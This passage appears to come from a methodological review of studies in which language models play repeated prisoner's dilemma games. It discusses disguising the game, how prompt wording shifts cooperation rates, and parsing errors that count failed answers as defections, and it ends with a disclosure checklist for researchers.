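Some researchers consider recognition less of a problem. *CHBench* (2025) argues that classic games cannot leak from training data because each is a class of games, not a single test item. This addresses the worry that a model has memorised a particular solution, but not Ong's result, where recognising the class was enough to mislead the models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* gives three reasons to believe that models reason in prisoner's dilemma tournaments: they face opponents they can't have seen before, different models play in different styles, and their written explanations adapt to the opponent. The first and third are reasonable evidence that models do more than recite. But different styles could come from different training,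 and a model can adapt its play while still starting from a strategy it has read about.

Several researchers now disguise the game. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* withholds the game's name and the type of opponent. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the moves blue and yellow and leaves out the prison story, as in the human experiment it imitates. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* calls them green and brown, but still gives a hint by including in its instructions that both players earn more if both choose green than if both choose brown. It also tells the model that its neighbours are human, although they are other LLM agents.

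A model can also recognise the game from its payoffs, because 5, 3, 1 and 0 are so common. Multiplying each by 7 and adding 12 gives 47, 33, 19 and 12. The incentives stay the same for a player who cares only about expected points, and grim trigger still needs a continuation probability of at least 0.5. If cooperation differs between the two versions, the change in numbers caused it.

A disguised game may also be harder to understand. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral wording. No model was locked into cooperation in any of the dilemmas, but the best model, Qwen2.5 72B, came close to an equilibrium in only 42% of the games, and Llama 3 70B did so in none. Defection in a disguised game could therefore result from confusion. An experimenter can check for this by first asking the agent what each player would earn for each combination of moves.

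### Persona, description and history

Two papers measure how much the presentation of a game affects language models' play when the rules stay the same. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues argue that a claim should be no stronger than the robustness checks that support it. The same team extends the analysis in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026). Both papers use a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same four models and 30 runs per condition. Their results are nearly identical, so they count as one piece of evidence.

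Ye and colleagues varied three parts of the prompt:

- They wrote a persona that seeks to maximise its long-term payoff as prose, as a bullet list or as a table.
- They described the game in standard terms, in moral terms or in terms of risk.
- They presented the history as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics.

The next table gives the largest change in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points, when each model played a copy of itself. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

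| What varied | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Form of the history | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with the prose persona and 23% with the bullet list. An experimenter could have reported either figure as the model's cooperation rate. Noise can't explain the large effects, but picking the largest of several differences exaggerates the smaller effects.

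The versions differed slightly in meaning. The prose asked the model to adjust its strategy "to gain advantage while staying competitive", whereas the list made gaining an advantage and staying competitive two separate commands. The moral description renamed defection as exploitation. The risk description presented cooperation as the safer move, which is wrong because a cooperator can earn 0 and a defector always earns at least 1. Some of the changes in behavior may therefore be responses to meaning as well as to form.

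The small effects of the history's form may also understate how much the form matters for retaliation. When players cooperate most of the time, the history contains few defections for them to retaliate against. To test whether the form affects retaliation, an experimenter would have to vary it in histories that contain a defection.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether interaction between models enlarges these effects by comparing games between copies of the same model with games against four scripted opponents: tit-for-tat, random play, constant cooperation and constant defection. The table shows the change in cooperation in percentage points. The rows for scripted opponents show the average over the four scripts.

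| Change of persona | Opponent | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to list | Scripted | 27.1 | 31.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| Prose to list | Copy | 75.2 | 77.7 | 35.7 | 1.3 |
| Prose to table | Scripted | 58.9 | 42.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Prose to table | Copy | 1.2 | 14.3 | 36.0 | 7.7 |

Changing the persona's format from prose to a list had a much larger effect in games between copies for three of the four models, and the paper's main text concentrates on this comparison. Changing it from prose to a table had a much smaller effect in games between copies for GPT-5.2 and Claude. For changes to the game's description and the form of the history, interaction reduced the effect more often than it increased it. Interaction can therefore enlarge an effect of wording, but it does not do so consistently. Some enlargement is to be expected, because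 both players receive the new persona in games between copies.

The figures for GPT-5.2 suggest that something else differed between the two kinds of game. Against constant cooperation, it earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the prose, the largest difference possible (5 instead of 3). With the table, it must therefore have defected in almost every round, including the first. Against its own copy, with the same table, it cooperated 97% of the time. The opponent's behaviour can't explain the different first moves, since no one had moved yet. The instructions probably differed. If so, the comparison mixes the effect of interaction with another effect of wording.

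GPT-5.2's cooperation also varied between experiments for no clear reason. The moral description raised its cooperation by 19 points, so the rate with the prose persona and the standard description was at most 81%. In the persona experiment, the same prose persona produced 98%. Some other detail of the prompt that wasn't under study apparently changed cooperation by at least 17 points.

### Answers that fail

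Pechon-Elkins and Chun, whose correction about the hidden end of the game came up earlier, found a more serious error when they compared their records with the models' raw answers. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), including hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, often reached the limit before writing anything visible.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kimi returned an empty answer for 1,498 of its 1,920 moves (78%), and the software recorded each one as a defection. The first version of the paper credited the model with "strategic defection timing". In Text-Dixit, where one player gives a clue to a scene and the other has to identify the scene, 86% of Kimi's moves failed a check that compares the recorded move with the raw answer.

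The false defections distorted the average for all seven models together.

| Rounds | Empty answers | Cooperation as recorded | Cooperation among real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5% | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| 3–4 | 10% | 85.9% | 95.4% |
| 5–6 | 13% | 82.0% | 93.8% |
| 7–8 | 15% | 79.5% | 93.0% |
| 9–10 | 15% | 76.1% | 89.4% |
| 11–15 | 15% | 76.0% | 89.5% |

Most of the recorded decline in cooperation came from a growing share of empty answers, which were counted as defections, although it looks like the slow breakdown that retaliation or the approaching end of a game would cause. The real answers may also be affected, because Pechon-Elkins and Chun let the games continue after each false defection. Part of the fall in cooperation among real answers, from 94.5% to 89.5%, could be retaliation against defections that no model chose.

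When software replaces an unusable answer with a default value, the direction of the error depends on that value. In an auction, the software substituted half the bidder's private value, which is the equilibrium bid, so Kimi looked like a perfect bidder. In a punishment stage the default is usually zero, as in Teo's experiment, so a failed answer looks like a refusal to punish.

Failed answers can also look like retaliation if they are more common after a defection. Suppose an agent always means to cooperate, but its answers fail 5% of the time after its partner cooperates and 25% of the time after its partner defects, because it reasons for longer after a defection. If failures count as defections, its recorded cooperation drops from 95% to 75% after a defection. If the agent instead always means to punish defectors, and failures count as zero punishment, it appears to leave a quarter of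 defections unpunished.

Even rare failures matter in a group. If 2% of answers fail and count as defections, a group of four has a 55% chance of at least one false defection in ten rounds. Four grim trigger players would never return to cooperation after it.

Deleting the failed answers can still leave a sample that overstates cooperation. *Exploit or conform?* reports that once most of the community believed in cooperation, models reasoned for much longer before defecting than before cooperating, so a tight limit would remove more defections than cooperative moves. It is better to raise the limit, ask again, and stop the game if the agent still gives no move. For completed games, a researcher can calculate the result twice, counting all failures first as defections and then as cooperation. In rounds 11 to 15 of the example, this gives a range of 76% to 91%.

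A parser can also record a move that the model didn't make. In the auction, a backup rule used the first number in the text as the bid, which changed between 1% and 11% of the bids of three models. In a public goods game, a similar rule could record the remark "player 3 contributed 10 tokens" as a punishment of 3 points.

Analysis software can introduce a similar error. Pechon-Elkins and Chun reported that two models never bluffed after a change of wording, but only because their program returned zero when it failed to find the data it needed. After correction, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time under every wording, while GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 8% to at least 65% when the wording changed.

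### What to disclose

Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers first state their claim, then decide which changes should not affect it, and finally report which changes they tested and which they did not. In response to the objection that this takes too many resources, they say that an exploratory study needs fewer checks than policy advice does. Better design also reduces the resources needed. When Ye and colleagues had each model play against its copy, they varied one part of the prompt at a time, using ten conditions of 30 games each. They could have learned more from the same 300 games by spreading them over all 36 combinations of persona, description and history, much as Alsobay and colleagues varied several features at once.

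A report on punishment and reward among language models should include at least the following:

- the full prompt for a typical round, with the exact goal and any persona
- the names and order of the moves, and whether these changed between games
- what the agents knew about the length of the game and about their partners, and whether it was true
- how many past rounds the agents could read, in what form, and whether the history included punishments
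- the exact model version, its temperature, the length limit, and whether the model could reason before answering
- the parser's rule, the number of repeated requests and the default for a failed answer
- the share of failed answers for each model, condition and round, and the main result with failures counted both ways
- the number of independent games per condition
- the changes of wording, labels and payoffs that the researchers tried, including those that altered the result
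- the raw answers, with a mark on every move that the software filled in
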